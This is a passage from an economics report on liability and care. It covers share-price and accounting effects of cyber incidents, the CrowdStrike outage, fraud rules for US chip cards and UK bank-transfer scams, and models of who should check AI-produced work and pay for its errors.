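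Maréchal and colleagues argue that those studies understated the uncertainty in their results. Many of the affected companies are technology firms whose shares tend to move together, so a hundred incidents provide less information than a hundred unrelated events would. If *n* companies have an average correlation *r* in the part of their returns that the market does not explain, the uncertainty in the average loss grows by a factor of √(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). For the 48 companies in one of the tests, a correlation of 0.012 adds about 25%. Shares also become more volatile when bad news arrives. After corrections for both problems, the average loss was no longer statistically significant.

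Investors may still react to security incidents. The estimated loss in that test was about 0.8%, and the corrected statistics imply a range from roughly a 2.3% loss to a 0.7% gain. For a company worth $10 billion, that is between a $230 million loss and a $70 million gain. Romanosky's typical bill of $200,000 would be 0.002% of such a company's value, far too little for an event study to detect.

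Maréchal and colleagues compared eleven types of incident and found a significant effect only for data breaches. The estimated loss was about 1.3% of a company's value by one method, significant only at the lenient 10% level, and 1.2% by another, significant at the usual 5% level. With eleven types compared, one result of that strength could easily be luck. The average loss from a data breach was $1.9 billion, but the median was only $105 million. The abstract also reports a 5.2% loss for healthcare companies, but that loss is not significant in the main results, and the second method shows a small gain for healthcare companies hit by anything other than a data breach.

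Security failures may hurt small companies more than large ones. In *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, Block (2025) studied 54 reports that US companies filed under a 2023 rule on incidents important to investors. From the day before the filing to five trading days after it, shares fell by 3.1% on average. Companies worth less than $2 billion lost 7.5%, while larger ones gained 0.4%. Block did not adjust for overall market movements, so some of these changes may be unrelated to the incidents. But the pattern is plausible, because a $5 million bill is 1% of the value of a $500 million company and 0.01% of the value of a $50 billion one. Maréchal and colleagues left out companies worth less than $300 million, which may partly explain why they found a smaller effect.

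Over a longer period, the losses look larger. In April 2026 Mishra published a study by ISS, a company that advises investors and sells cyber-risk scores. It covers 176 incidents from 2022 to 2024 that each affected at least 10,000 people. The companies' shares lagged the average for the Russell 3000, a broad index of US companies, by 0.8% after 51 trading days and by 4.9% after 251, about a year. ISS reports no test of whether chance could explain the gap. It used share prices only up to the end of 2024, so the one-year figure must leave out nearly all the incidents that companies reported in 2024.

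A year of poor returns is also hard to blame on one incident. CISA warns that weak security may be just one symptom of bad management. A badly run company would then suffer more breaches and also lag the market, even if the breaches did not hurt its share price. ISS also compared companies within the same sector, and those with incidents lagged by 6.1% in finance and 6.9% in health care after 251 trading days, so the mix of industries does not seem to explain the gap. But companies in the same sector still differ in size, debt and management. In health care, the gap had shrunk to 2.1% by day 299.

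### What changes in the accounts

*How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?* (Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore, 2026) uses companies' accounts instead of their share prices. For each of 338 incidents at US public companies, it compares the affected company with another in the same industry that had been similar in size and profitability, from four quarters before the incident to four quarters after. If the two companies would otherwise have changed in the same way, any new difference between them is the effect of the incident. The paired companies showed no significant sign of diverging before the incidents.

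Selling and administrative costs rose by about 4% in the quarter after the incident and by about 7% in each of the next two, relative to the matched companies. For a company with $500 million a quarter in such costs, a 7% increase is $35 million. By the fourth quarter the estimated increase was 5.6% and no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. Liabilities, which include debts and unpaid bills, peaked in the second quarter at 6.9% above those of the matched companies, and that effect had also faded by the fourth.

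Income from continuing operations was significantly lower in the third quarter. Mutallimov and colleagues estimated a fall of 3.8 on a transformed scale that can handle losses as well as profits. The size of the fall is hard to state because this scale does not give percentages. If the accounts are in dollars, it is about the same as one company in ten going from a $30 million profit to a $30 million loss while the others did not change.

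Data breaches and ransomware affected companies' finances differently. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Operating income fell in the third and fourth quarters after such attacks, but liabilities did not rise. After data breaches, liabilities rose by as much as 13%, but there was no lasting fall in operating income. A likely reason is that ransomware stops the company's own work, while a data breach mainly harms the people whose data is exposed. If so, companies bear much more of the harm from ransomware than from data breaches.

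The extra liabilities after a data breach are not all losses. The companies' assets also rose, and they spent more on equipment and research. Some of the money probably paid for overdue security work, and some may have paid for growth unrelated to the breach. The amounts are far larger than Romanosky's typical $200,000, partly because these are large public companies, with average assets of $27 billion before the incident.

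The share-price and accounting studies disagree about which incidents do the most damage. Maréchal and colleagues found that data breaches lowered share prices and ransomware did not, while Mutallimov and colleagues found that ransomware lowered earnings and data breaches did not. Both could be right, because lawsuits over stolen data may take more than a year to show up in the accounts, and investors may expect a ransomware attack to hurt earnings for only a year. But neither pattern is strong enough to rule out chance.

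### What a flaw costs the vendor

Most companies in these studies were victims of an attack, and many had not written the software that let the attackers in. Telang and Wattal (2005), in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, look at the vendor instead. They model a flaw's cost to the vendor as the cost of the patch plus λ times the users' losses. λ is the share of those losses that the vendor bears through lost sales, a damaged reputation or legal liability. It depends on how readily customers punish the vendor and how much competition it faces.

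Telang and Wattal studied 146 announcements of flaws in the products of 18 vendors between January 1999 and May 2004. On the day of the announcement, the vendor's shares fell by 0.63% more than the market's movement would predict, an average loss of $860 million. The fall was about 0.8 percentage points larger when no patch was ready, which gives vendors a reason to write patches quickly. The fall was also 0.75 points larger when the flaw could expose confidential information.

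These losses may not have lasted. Two days after the announcement, the total fall was 0.47% and no longer significant. More than 40% of the announcements concerned Microsoft, which lost an average of $920 million each time. If those losses had been permanent, Microsoft would have lost about $55 billion over some 60 announcements in less than five and a half years. That seems far too much, since software vendors owed their customers almost nothing for such flaws. But an event study can also miss part of the cost. If investors expect a vendor to announce several flaws a year, they already pay less for its shares, and only an unexpectedly bad flaw moves the price.

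### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. No attacker was involved. CrowdStrike's own review found that a bug in its automated checker had let the faulty file pass. The company had also not tried the update on a small group of customers first, and customers had no setting to delay updates of this kind. CrowdStrike was therefore the party best placed to prevent the crash.

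Parametrix, a company that analyses outages for insurers, estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. That figure leaves out losses to smaller companies, companies in other countries and stranded travellers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its own loss at $500 million.

CrowdStrike's standard contract caps damages, as a typical software licence does. In August 2024 its lawyers told Delta that the contract capped any liability in the single-digit millions of dollars, which would be less than 2% of the loss Delta claimed. They also blamed Delta for recovering more slowly than other airlines. If they are right, Delta could have prevented part of the loss itself.

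Delta sued in a Georgia court that October. Contractual caps often do not protect a company from claims of gross negligence (extreme carelessness). In May 2025 the judge let Delta pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, without deciding whether they were true. If Delta wins on those claims, vendors could expect to pay a larger share of customers' losses, at least for the worst failures.

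CrowdStrike's shares fell by 11% on the day of the outage. This took about $9 billion off its market value, more than the $5.4 billion that Parametrix estimated CrowdStrike's largest US customers had lost. But the shares had regained their old price by early 2025. CrowdStrike reported about $55 million in costs related to the outage over the next two full quarters, or about 1% of the $5.4 billion. It also gave customers free products and extra time on their subscriptions, and nearly all its customers stayed.

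### How large the internalised share looks

A vendor whose contracts cap damages probably bears, through legal liability, a few per cent at most of the losses its failure causes. Damage to its reputation may add a lot to that share or almost nothing. CrowdStrike lost more than its largest US customers did if the fall in its shares on the day of the outage measured its true loss, but very little if the later recovery is a better guide. The recovery may understate the loss, because the shares might have risen further without the outage.

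A vendor can lose more from a security failure than its share of the harm. When a customer leaves for a rival, the vendor loses a sale and the rival gains one, so society may lose very little, but the vendor still has a reason to prevent the failure. Share prices can therefore show how strong a company's incentives are, but not how much of the harm it pays for.

None of these studies measured the harm to people whose data a company loses, which is the main obstacle to estimating the company's share of the total harm. Suppose that a breach costs the company $170,000, the median in Romanosky's data, and exposes the records of 200,000 people. If each person loses $20 in money and time, the company bears about 4% of the total harm. If each loses $1, it bears 46%. Companies hit by ransomware probably bear a larger share because the attack stops their own work, although their customers and suppliers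 lose money too.

Companies seem to consider more than what the law makes them pay. In the earlier example, a company that bore 2.5% of the harm would spend nothing on security. CrowdStrike's contracts made it responsible for at most about 2.5% of Delta's loss, yet it checked its updates before releasing them, presumably because it expected a serious failure to drive away customers as well as require it to pay damages.

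## What happened to fraud when the law changed who bears the loss?

If liability makes companies more careful, changing who pays should change how much care they take. Payment fraud is the best place to test this. When a criminal takes money from an account, a law or contract determines whether the customer, the bank or a shop bears the loss, and those rules differ between countries and have changed over time.

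In the United Kingdom, losses from bank-transfer scams fell by about a fifth after banks had to start refunding most victims. In the United States, card companies made shops without a chip reader pay for counterfeit fraud. More than three million shops then started accepting chip cards, but total card fraud did not fall.

### Disputed cash withdrawals

Suppose a customer denies making a $200 cash-machine withdrawal. In the United States, the bank had to prove that she was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, she had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson reports that US banks suffered much less fraud, even though they spent less on security than the European banks.

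US banks' lower spending is surprising, because a bank that bears more of the loss has more reason to spend on preventing it. Anderson argues that US banks spent more effectively. Anderson and Moore suggest that moral hazard made British banks careless, because their staff knew that nobody would take customers' complaints seriously. Complaints can also reveal security weaknesses, and a bank that has to refund a disputed withdrawal has a reason to find out how it happened. If the bank blames the customer instead, it may not discover the weakness until many criminals are using it.

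American and British banks used similar technology, which makes liability a more likely explanation. But the countries differed in other ways too, and a later comparison points in the opposite direction. Hayashi (2019) found that the US had a higher overall rate of card fraud than Australia, France or the UK, although US rules still protected cardholders from most losses. Making companies pay for fraud therefore does not guarantee that they will keep it low. Hayashi suggests that the US rate was higher because the country had fewer safeguards and a different mix of payments.

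### Losses reported to the FBI

In *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs*, Moore divides the crimes reported to the FBI into two groups. Banks and other intermediaries usually bear the loss from the first group, which includes stolen cards and phishing (tricking people into revealing passwords). Victims usually bear the loss from the second, which includes fake investments and romance scams.

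| Who usually bears the loss | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks and other intermediaries | $915 million | $895 million | $628 million |
| Victims | $6.7 billion | $9.9 billion | $11.5 billion |

In 2023, losses from crimes where victims usually pay were 18 times as large as losses from crimes where banks usually pay, although the FBI received fewer reports of the first kind. Moore concludes that banks control fraud well when they have to pay for it and make less effort when they do not.

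However, the crimes also differ in how much a thief can take. A stolen card has a limit, but a company that pays a fake invoice can lose far more in one payment. Fake invoices and similar payment frauds against businesses cost an average of $137,000 per report in 2023, and investment scams cost $115,000. Together they made up about two-thirds of the losses that victims bore. The remaining $4 billion is still six times the intermediaries' total.

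Differences in reporting may explain more of the gap. A customer whose bank has refunded a stolen payment has little reason to complain to the FBI. The Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)* puts fraud on large banks' debit cards at $17.63 per $10,000 of payments in 2023. If other banks' cards had the same rate, debit-card fraud alone cost about $8 billion that year. Credit-card and cheque fraud reported to the FBI came to only $174 million. Many victims of investment scams also don't report them, so the true ratio is unknown, but it could be far below 18.

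Between 2021 and 2023, reported losses fell by 31% for the kinds of fraud where intermediaries pay and rose by 72% for those where victims pay. Moore argues that criminals turned to crimes that banks had less reason to stop. If so, the gap overstates how much liability reduces total fraud, because each dollar that moves is subtracted from one group and added to the other, which widens the gap by two dollars. Lawmakers may also have made banks liable mainly for the kinds of fraud they could already control.

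Moore's own experience shows that a company may not help prevent a loss it does not have to cover. In April 2024 he paid $789.99 to a scammer who sent him a payment request through PayPal. He reported it the next evening. PayPal closed the case 18 minutes later because he had made the payment himself, and suggested that he contact the seller. The money did not leave his bank for another 31 hours, so calling the bank immediately would probably have stopped the payment. PayPal's messages that evening did not suggest this. Neither PayPal nor the bank refunded him.

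### Chip cards in the United States

A card's magnetic stripe contains the same data at every payment, so a criminal who copies it can make a working counterfeit. A chip creates a new code for each payment, so copying one is almost useless. But US banks generally bore the loss from counterfeit cards, while shops had to buy the chip readers.

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard changed who bears the loss through their own rules, without a new law. From 1 October 2015, a shop without a chip reader bore the loss when someone used a counterfeit of a chip card. If the shop had a reader, or if the original card had no chip, the bank still paid.

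*The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018) compares merchants' fraud losses in a year before the change with those in the year after it. For in-person payments without a PIN, the share of sales that merchants lost to fraud rose sixfold. Fraud itself had not risen, so merchants were mainly paying for losses that banks used to bear. Merchants lost more than $9 per $10,000 of magnetic-stripe sales and about two cents per $10,000 of chip sales.

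Shops responded by installing chip readers. The number of places that accepted chip cards rose from 392,000 to more than 3.5 million, according to Visa figures reported by PYMNTS, a payments news site. Chip payments grew from less than 5% of in-person card payments in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022 for credit cards and ordinary debit cards, according to *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025).

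Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018) found in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016. But fraud in online and other remote payments rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion, so the total rose by about $400 million. As a share of all card payments, fraud barely changed.

Some criminals probably moved online because counterfeiting had become harder, as happened in many other countries that adopted chips. But online fraud was already growing. *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) reports that the fraud rate on Visa, Mastercard and similar debit networks rose from $14.30 per $10,000 of online payments in 2013 to $16.90 in 2015, before the rule could have had much effect. Over the next two years it rose by less than $2. Online shopping was also growing rapidly, so dollar losses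 would have increased even if the fraud rate had stayed the same.

The fall in counterfeiting did not last on those networks. Counterfeit fraud fell from $9.00 per $10,000 of in-person payments in 2015 to $6.60 in 2017, then rose to $9.10 in 2021. It was $8.00 in 2023, according to *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (Hayashi, 2026). Fraud with lost or stolen cards tripled between 2015 and 2023, to $4.80. On the debit networks that traditionally ask for a PIN, counterfeit fraud fell from $3.20 to $2.20.

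Criminals had found ways around the chip. They copied data from magnetic stripes onto cards with deliberately damaged chips, so that shop terminals read the stripe instead. Thieves could also use stolen cards in person without knowing a PIN, because US credit cards and many debit payments did not require one. In most other countries, chip cards came with PINs. In 2023, all in-person fraud on the Visa-type debit networks was $14.20 per $10,000, compared with $1.00 for Australian cards.

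Shops could do little about either problem. They could buy a reader, but banks and card networks decided whether cards had a magnetic stripe and whether they needed a PIN. Once a shop had a working reader, the bank was liable for counterfeit fraud again, so the shop had no financial reason to do more. The rule worked like a negligence standard that required only one precaution, which shops took.

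Some small and medium-sized shops bought chip readers but had to pay for counterfeit fraud while they waited for the readers to be certified. Visa then temporarily excused shops from frauds under $25 and limited how many frauds on one account a bank could pass on to them. Petrol stations did not have to bear counterfeit losses until October 2020, but the share of their sales that banks reclaimed because of fraud rose anyway. Hayashi and colleagues think criminals were exploiting magnetic stripes while they still could.

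Cardholders' share of debit-card fraud losses rose from under 2% in 2011 to 21.8% in 2023. Hayashi found no change in consumer protection up to 2021 that would explain the increase, and suggests that banks may have become stricter about refunds or customers may have become slower to report fraud. If banks did become stricter, they reduced their losses by rejecting claims, which does not prevent fraud.

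### Bank-transfer scams in the United Kingdom

In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a criminal tricks someone into making a bank transfer, for example to buy goods that do not exist. Many large UK banks had joined a voluntary code on refunds. In 2023 its members refunded 68% of their customers' losses, while most other payment firms refunded 17%. The bank where the criminal held an account usually paid nothing.

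In October 2024 the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) made refunds compulsory for most victims, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank must normally pay within five business days, and the bank that received the money covers half. The rule excludes transfers abroad and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. Banks can refuse to refund customers who did not take enough care, unless those customers were vulnerable.

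Suppose a receiving bank could prevent £100,000 of refundable scams by spending £40,000 on better checks of new accounts. Before the rule, the checks would have saved it nothing. Now it must pay half the refunds, so the checks save it £50,000 and are worth buying. If they cost £60,000, the bank would still refuse, even though they would prevent £100,000 of losses. The even split may also have weakened the incentive to prevent scams for banks that used to refund most of their customers' losses on their own, because they now share that bill with the receiving bank.

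Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned, covers the first year of the rule. Most of the 23 firms that supplied data had improved their monitoring of payments. Many had also added warnings for customers and looked harder for accounts that receive stolen money. At one firm that had not joined the voluntary code, the prospect of paying refunds led the chief executive to review the firm's fraud controls. The firm began to hold back risky payments and built new machine-learning models to detect scams. Its losses were about half what it had forecast.

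Scam losses were about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Losses per £1 million transferred fell from £181 to £116. Banks refunded 65% of all the money lost, up from 54%. The PSR (2026) reports 88% for the first 18 months, but that excludes claims that banks judged ineligible.

Frontier Economics had no control group, because the rule applied to every firm at once. Its best evidence that the rule caused the fall is that some firms improved much more than others. The five that had received the most scam money, relative to their total transfers, cut that rate by between 52% and 94%. The five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%, and some did not cut it at all. The firms with the most fraud had the most to lose from the new rule, but they also had the most room to improve, and firms tend to do better after an unusually bad year anyway. In interviews, firms said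 that the refunds had driven their spending, which makes the rule a more likely cause.

The figures include only scams that victims reported within six months. Victims may take 18 months on average to report investment scams, so the effect on those scams is still unknown.

Some of the fraud seems to have moved to transfers abroad, which the rule does not cover. Losses from these scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Payment firms also spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, mostly on preventing fraud. If the rule caused the whole £73 million fall, its benefits exceeded these costs by £17 million to £29 million a year. Frontier Economics also considered a less favourable case, in which the rule caused all of the growth in scams abroad. Even after adding £18 million for scams that victims had not yet reported, the result ranged from a net cost of £4 million to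 a net benefit of £8 million. The true benefit could be larger, because scams might have increased without the rule.

Refunds could also make customers careless. Banks rejected only about 3% of claims for lack of care by the customer, although some banks found this exception hard to use. But only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the rule. People who don't know they can get a refund have no reason to be less careful, so carelessness could increase as more people learn about the rule.

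Online platforms and telecoms companies bear none of the refund costs, although about 60% of fraud losses begin with contact through their services. Some of Frontier Economics' interviewees argued that the rule therefore leaves out companies that could prevent scams. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation for December 2026 on changes to the PSR's scam policies.

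### When making someone pay leads to more care

Liability worked best when the party that had to pay could see the risk, act on it and afford the losses. We can apply these conditions to AI-produced work by asking who could have caught a particular error.

A party can see the risk only if it has access to the work and knows enough about its purpose to recognise a mistake. Moore argues that banks are better able than their customers to spot fake invoices, because a company may never have seen one, while its bank has seen many and has records of past payments. But a money-transfer company such as Western Union usually does not know what a payment is for.

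The party that bears the loss must also be able to run the check that would catch the error, or refuse to release the work. US shops could install chip readers but could not make cards require a PIN. A rule that excused AI errors whenever a firm had run one particular test would probably lead firms to run that test, even if it missed most errors.

Most UK payment firms could afford the refunds. For most of those with available figures, annual refund costs either fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, and the £85,000 limit keeps any single claim manageable. But a small firm that uses AI to produce work for thousands of people could easily be unable to pay the damages if that work harmed them.

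The billing program described earlier, which cut off 2,000 households and cost them $1 million, shows how the conditions can point to different parties:

| Party | Could it see the tariff fault? | Could it prevent the harm? | Could it pay $1 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | No, it never saw the program or the tariff rules | Only by making its system more reliable in general | Probably |
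| Software firm | Only if it learned the tariff rules | Yes, with tests written with the supplier | No, if it has $200,000 and no insurance |
| Electricity supplier | Yes, by comparing the new bills with the old ones | Yes, by running both programs for a month | Probably |

Only the supplier meets all three conditions. If it had to compensate the households, it would have a reason to compare the programs itself and to insist on tests before buying. For an ordinary coding error, it would be better for the software firm to bear the loss, but the firm would need insurance or more capital.

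For the liable party to bear the losses, victims also have to claim them. A scam victim can see that money is missing and ask the bank for a refund. UK firms closed 82% of these claims within five business days. A household affected by the billing fault would first have to find out what went wrong. If nobody notices an error in AI-produced work, nobody makes a claim, and the party that could have caught it pays nothing.

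## What do economic models predict about checking AI work?

Economists have begun to model who will check AI systems and their work, and who should pay when those systems do harm. Their models mostly predict too little checking when firms bear only part of the harm. They also describe problems that higher damages would not solve, such as rival firms using the knowledge that checking produces for free, or developers underestimating how much harm their systems may do.

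### Why checking may fall behind

Catalini and colleagues give every task two costs. Automating a task costs its complexity divided by the product of computing power and accumulated knowledge, so doubling computing power halves the cost. Checking the result costs *wt*/*S*, where *w* is a human expert's wage, *t* is how long errors take to come to light, and *S* is the expert's experience. Computing power does not appear in the second formula, so the model assumes, rather than shows, that automating work gets cheaper faster than checking it.

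A firm uses AI for a task if that costs less than paying a worker. It checks the result if checking costs less than it is willing to spend. Some programming errors show up in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years to become apparent. As computing power grows, firms automate more tasks of both kinds, but checking remains expensive for tasks whose errors are slow to appear.

Hiring better experts may not make checking cheaper. If a reviewer with four times the usual experience works four times as fast but earns eight times as much, each check costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues expect the cost of each check to rise wherever pay rises faster than experience, and they conclude that only firms facing large penalties for errors will hire the best reviewers.

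Experience may also become scarcer. In the model, people gain it by doing routine work or by deliberate practice. If half of the routine work shifts to AI and nobody practises instead, the stock of experience eventually falls by half, which doubles the cost of checking at the same wage.

These predictions depend on people remaining the main checkers. Catalini and colleagues accept that AI can check work more cheaply than people, but they expect it to make the same mistakes as the system it checks.

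### How much checking firms choose to do

In the same model, each firm that uses AI chooses an amount of checking effort *v*, which costs *κ*(*v*). Each further unit of effort costs more than the last. Firms stop where

*κ*′(*v*) = *ϑ*(1 − *τ*)*Lₐ* ∂*sᵥ*/∂*V*

The symbols have these meanings:

- *κ*′(*v*) is the cost of a little more effort.
- *ϑ* is the firm's internalised share of the harm.
- *τ* measures how well the AI does what people want, from 0 to 1, so 1 − *τ* is roughly the share of its work that is wrong.
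- *Lₐ* is the amount of work that AI does.
- *sᵥ* is the share of that work that people can afford to check.
- *V* is the combined effort of all firms, and ∂*sᵥ*/∂*V* is how much *sᵥ* rises when *V* rises a little.

The right-hand side is the harm that a little more effort prevents, multiplied by the fraction the firm bears. The best level of effort for society is the one a firm would choose if *ϑ* were 1.

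With a quadratic cost, *κ*(*v*) = ½*av*², the cost of a little more effort is *av*. The condition then gives

*v* = *ϑ*(1 − *τ*)*Lₐ*(∂*sᵥ*/∂*V*)/*a*

If each unit of checking effort adds the same amount to *sᵥ*, a firm's effort is proportional to *ϑ*, the share of the harm it bears. For example, a firm that bears a fifth of the harm does a fifth of the checking that would be best.

Suppose AI produces 1,000 pieces of work, a tenth of them are wrong, and each error that gets through costs society $1,000. One unit of effort raises the checked share by one percentage point and so prevents one error. If *a* is $50, the best level of effort for society is 20 units, which costs $10,000 and prevents $20,000 of harm. Firms that bear 20% of the harm stop at 4 units, which cost $400 and prevent $4,000 of harm. They do a fifth of the checking but achieve 36% of the possible net benefit, because the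 first checks are the cheapest.

### Knowledge that other firms can use

When a firm checks its work, it can protect its customers and third parties from harm. It may also help other firms by discovering a new kind of error or building a testing tool they can use. Making the firm pay for its own errors gives it a reason to prevent the harm, but not to help other firms.

Catalini and colleagues combine these two benefits in one formula that their assumptions do not quite support. In the formula, checking prevents harm only by raising the combined effort *V*, but they assume infinitely many firms, each too small to affect *V*. Even a firm that had to pay for all the harm from its own work would therefore gain nothing from checking.

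The problem is smaller with a limited number of firms, but it does not disappear. Suppose *n* equal firms each pay for a fraction *ϑ* of the harm from their own work, and *V* is their average effort. One more unit of effort by a single firm raises the average by 1/*n*. With the quadratic cost, each firm does *ϑ*/*n* of the best amount of checking. Ten firms that pay for all the harm they cause would each do a tenth of the best amount.

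The formula holds if *ϑ* is the share a firm receives of its effort's total value to society, including the value of the harm it helps other firms prevent. Under that definition, however, making a firm liable for its own errors cannot raise *ϑ* to 1.

In practice, much of the benefit of checking comes from catching errors in the firm's own work. Suppose this accounts for 80% of the benefit, and knowledge that others use accounts for the other 20%. With the quadratic cost, a small firm that pays for all its harm would do 80% of the best amount of checking, and one that pays for a fifth of it would do 16%. Liability could then remove most of the shortfall, and shared testing tools or public funding might remove the rest. Catalini and colleagues don't estimate how the benefit divides. Tests of one billing program probably help few other firms, but a new way to find billing errors could help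 many.

In a simpler version of the model, with one firm and no shared knowledge, full liability would lead to the right amount of checking. This version also predicts that a firm will spend more on checking as it uses more AI, and less as the AI becomes more reliable.

### Should the developer or the operator pay?

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) examines which party should be liable when an expert relies on a faulty AI system. The expert (the operator) chooses between a safe option and a risky one. For instance, a software firm might keep a customer's old program or replace it with a new one.

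The risky option earns the operator an amount of money *V*. With probability *q*, conditions are bad and the risky option causes harm *H* to a third party. The operator may also suffer a loss *d* to its reputation. An AI system recommends one of the options. With probability *ρ*, it is reliable and its recommendation is right. Otherwise it hallucinates, and its recommendation is no better than a coin toss.

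Before acting, the operator can pay *k* to check the recommendation. The check detects a hallucination with probability *m*. If the AI and the check both favour the risky option and harm still follows, the operator pays a fraction *γ* of *H* and the developer pays the rest.

An operator who pays for all the harm checks exactly when the benefit to society is worth the cost of checking. But the developer then has no reason to make its system more accurate, because customers cannot see how accurate it is and so will not pay more for a better one. If the developer pays for the harm instead, it has a reason to improve the system, but the operator has less reason to check.

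The case for making the developer liable depends on customers being unable to see how accurate the system is. De Chiara and colleagues show that if customers could see this, they would pay more for a more accurate system. Making the operator liable would then give both parties the right incentives.

### What a check is worth

Let *q* = 0.5, *ρ* = 0.8, *m* = 0.8, *V* = 20, *H* = 100 and *d* = 0, with amounts in thousands of dollars. Of 100 recommendations to take the risky option, 80 are reliable, 10 are hallucinations that happen to be right, and 10 are hallucinations that are wrong. Checking finds 16 of the 20 hallucinations, 8 right and 8 wrong.

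Suppose the operator switches to the safe option whenever a check finds a hallucination. In the 8 cases where the AI was wrong, this avoids 800 of harm. But the operator gives up a gain of 20 in all 16 cases, or 320 in total. Per recommendation, the check avoids 8 of harm and gives up 3.2 of gains, so it is worth 8*γ* − 3.2 to the operator:

| Share of the harm the operator bears | Harm it avoids paying for | Gains it gives up | Value of the check | Does it buy a check costing 3? |
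|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.0 | 3.2 | 4.8 | Yes |
| 50% | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 | No |
| 30% | 2.4 | 3.2 | 0 | No |

An operator who bears less than 40% of the harm would take the risky option even after finding a hallucination. Without a useful recommendation, the chance of harm returns to 50%, so the operator expects to gain 20 and lose 50*γ*, which is a net profit when *γ* is below 0.4. The check is worth nothing to this operator because it cannot change the decision.

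The check is worth 4.8 to society regardless of who pays for the harm, and it costs 3, so the operator should buy it. But the operator will do so only if it bears at least 77.5% of the harm. In the quadratic example above, a firm with any liability does some checking because it can buy a small amount, whereas this operator must buy a whole check or none.

The model also assumes that a check never rejects a reliable recommendation. If the check in the example made mistakes as often as the AI code reviewers that Shen and colleagues tested, it would be worth only about 1 to an operator who bears all the harm, and that operator would be right not to spend 3 on it.

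### How the best rule changes as AI improves

In their first proposition, De Chiara and colleagues compare liability rules when the AI's accuracy is fixed. Making the developer pay for harm usually leads the operator to check too little and take too many risks. But it can also lead to too much checking, because an operator that worries about its reputation but does not pay for the harm may use a system too inaccurate to be worth using, and then check its recommendations.

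De Chiara and colleagues also say that developer liability can make the operator too cautious, but this does not follow from their formulas. Any plan, including checking first, that is worthwhile for an operator who pays for the harm is at least as attractive to one who does not. So with accuracy fixed, the operator has no reason to choose the safe option more often when the developer pays.

The second proposition adds the developer's decision to invest in improving its system. Operator liability can be better than developer liability only if it leads to worthwhile checking. If the system is accurate enough before that investment, developer liability is always better.

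The worked example shows how this can happen. Suppose raising accuracy by a fraction *x* costs the developer 250*x*² per recommendation. A developer who pays for all the harm, and expects no checking, then raises accuracy by five percentage points. One who pays for half raises it by two and a half points. After subtracting all costs and harm, the average benefit of each recommendation, favourable or not, is:

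| Who pays for the harm | Benefit if accuracy starts at 80% | Benefit if accuracy starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | 5.90 | 7.50 |
| Each pays half | 5.47 | 7.97 |
| The developer | 5.63 | 8.13 |

If the AI's accuracy starts at 80%, an operator who must pay for all the harm will check its work, and that checking is worth more than the improvement developer liability would bring. At 90%, a check costing 3 is no longer worthwhile, so operator liability leads to neither checking nor improvement. Developer liability becomes the better rule once starting accuracy reaches about 82%.

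An equal split of liability is the worst of the three rules at 80%. The operator bears too little of the harm to make checking worthwhile, and the developer has only half the incentive to improve its system. This differs from De Chiara and colleagues' suggestion that sharing liability would bring part of the benefit of each rule, because a partial incentive to buy a check is useless if the operator still doesn't buy one.

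### When better AI ends checking too soon

An operator should stop checking once the AI is accurate enough. In the example, a check costing 3 is worthwhile until accuracy reaches 87.5%, but an operator who bears only 75% of the harm stops checking when accuracy reaches about 78.6%.

An improvement in accuracy from 78% to 80% would therefore lead this operator to stop checking too soon. The average benefit of a recommendation to take the risky option would fall from 11.3 at 78% with checking to 10 at 80% without it. Society would be worse off because the operator would no longer catch the remaining errors.

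De Chiara and colleagues show in their third proposition that better AI can also lead the operator to stop checking while checking is still worthwhile for society when the developer pays for all the harm. In that case, the operator checks only to protect its reputation. The developer may then have to make up for the lost checking by spending more on accuracy than it would like.

Better checking can also lead to less accurate AI. If operators catch 80% of hallucinations, the developer pays only for the rest, so each improvement in accuracy saves it a fifth of what it would without checking. Spending somewhat less on accuracy is then sensible, but the developer may cut spending by more than is best for society. Stronger concern for reputation can have a similar effect. Operators may refuse to rely on the system unless it is very accurate, and the developer may decide that reaching that standard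 costs too much.

### Paying only if the operator did not check

A court could instead hold the operator liable if it did not check, and the developer liable if the operator did. This gives the operator a strong reason to check. In the worked example, it would pay up to 6.8 for a check worth 4.8 to society, because checking also frees it from liability. This assumes that the court can see what the check found, so that an operator who ignores a detected hallucination remains liable.

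If the court can see only that a check took place, the operator would pay up to 10 for a check and take the risky option regardless of the result, so the check would be worth nothing to society. The rule on chip readers in American shops had a similar weakness.

De Chiara and colleagues compare this conditional rule with the other two in their fourth proposition. If courts can verify that a check took place, simply making the operator pay can be the best of the three rules only if checking is worth its cost, the AI's starting accuracy is neither very low nor very high, reputation matters little, and courts cannot verify what the check found.

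The conditional rule may be impractical because proving what an operator found could be expensive. A signature saying that someone had reviewed the work would not be enough, so a court might need the reviewer's notes or a record of the tests. But the operator would have a reason not to record any problems.

### When a firm cannot pay for all the harm

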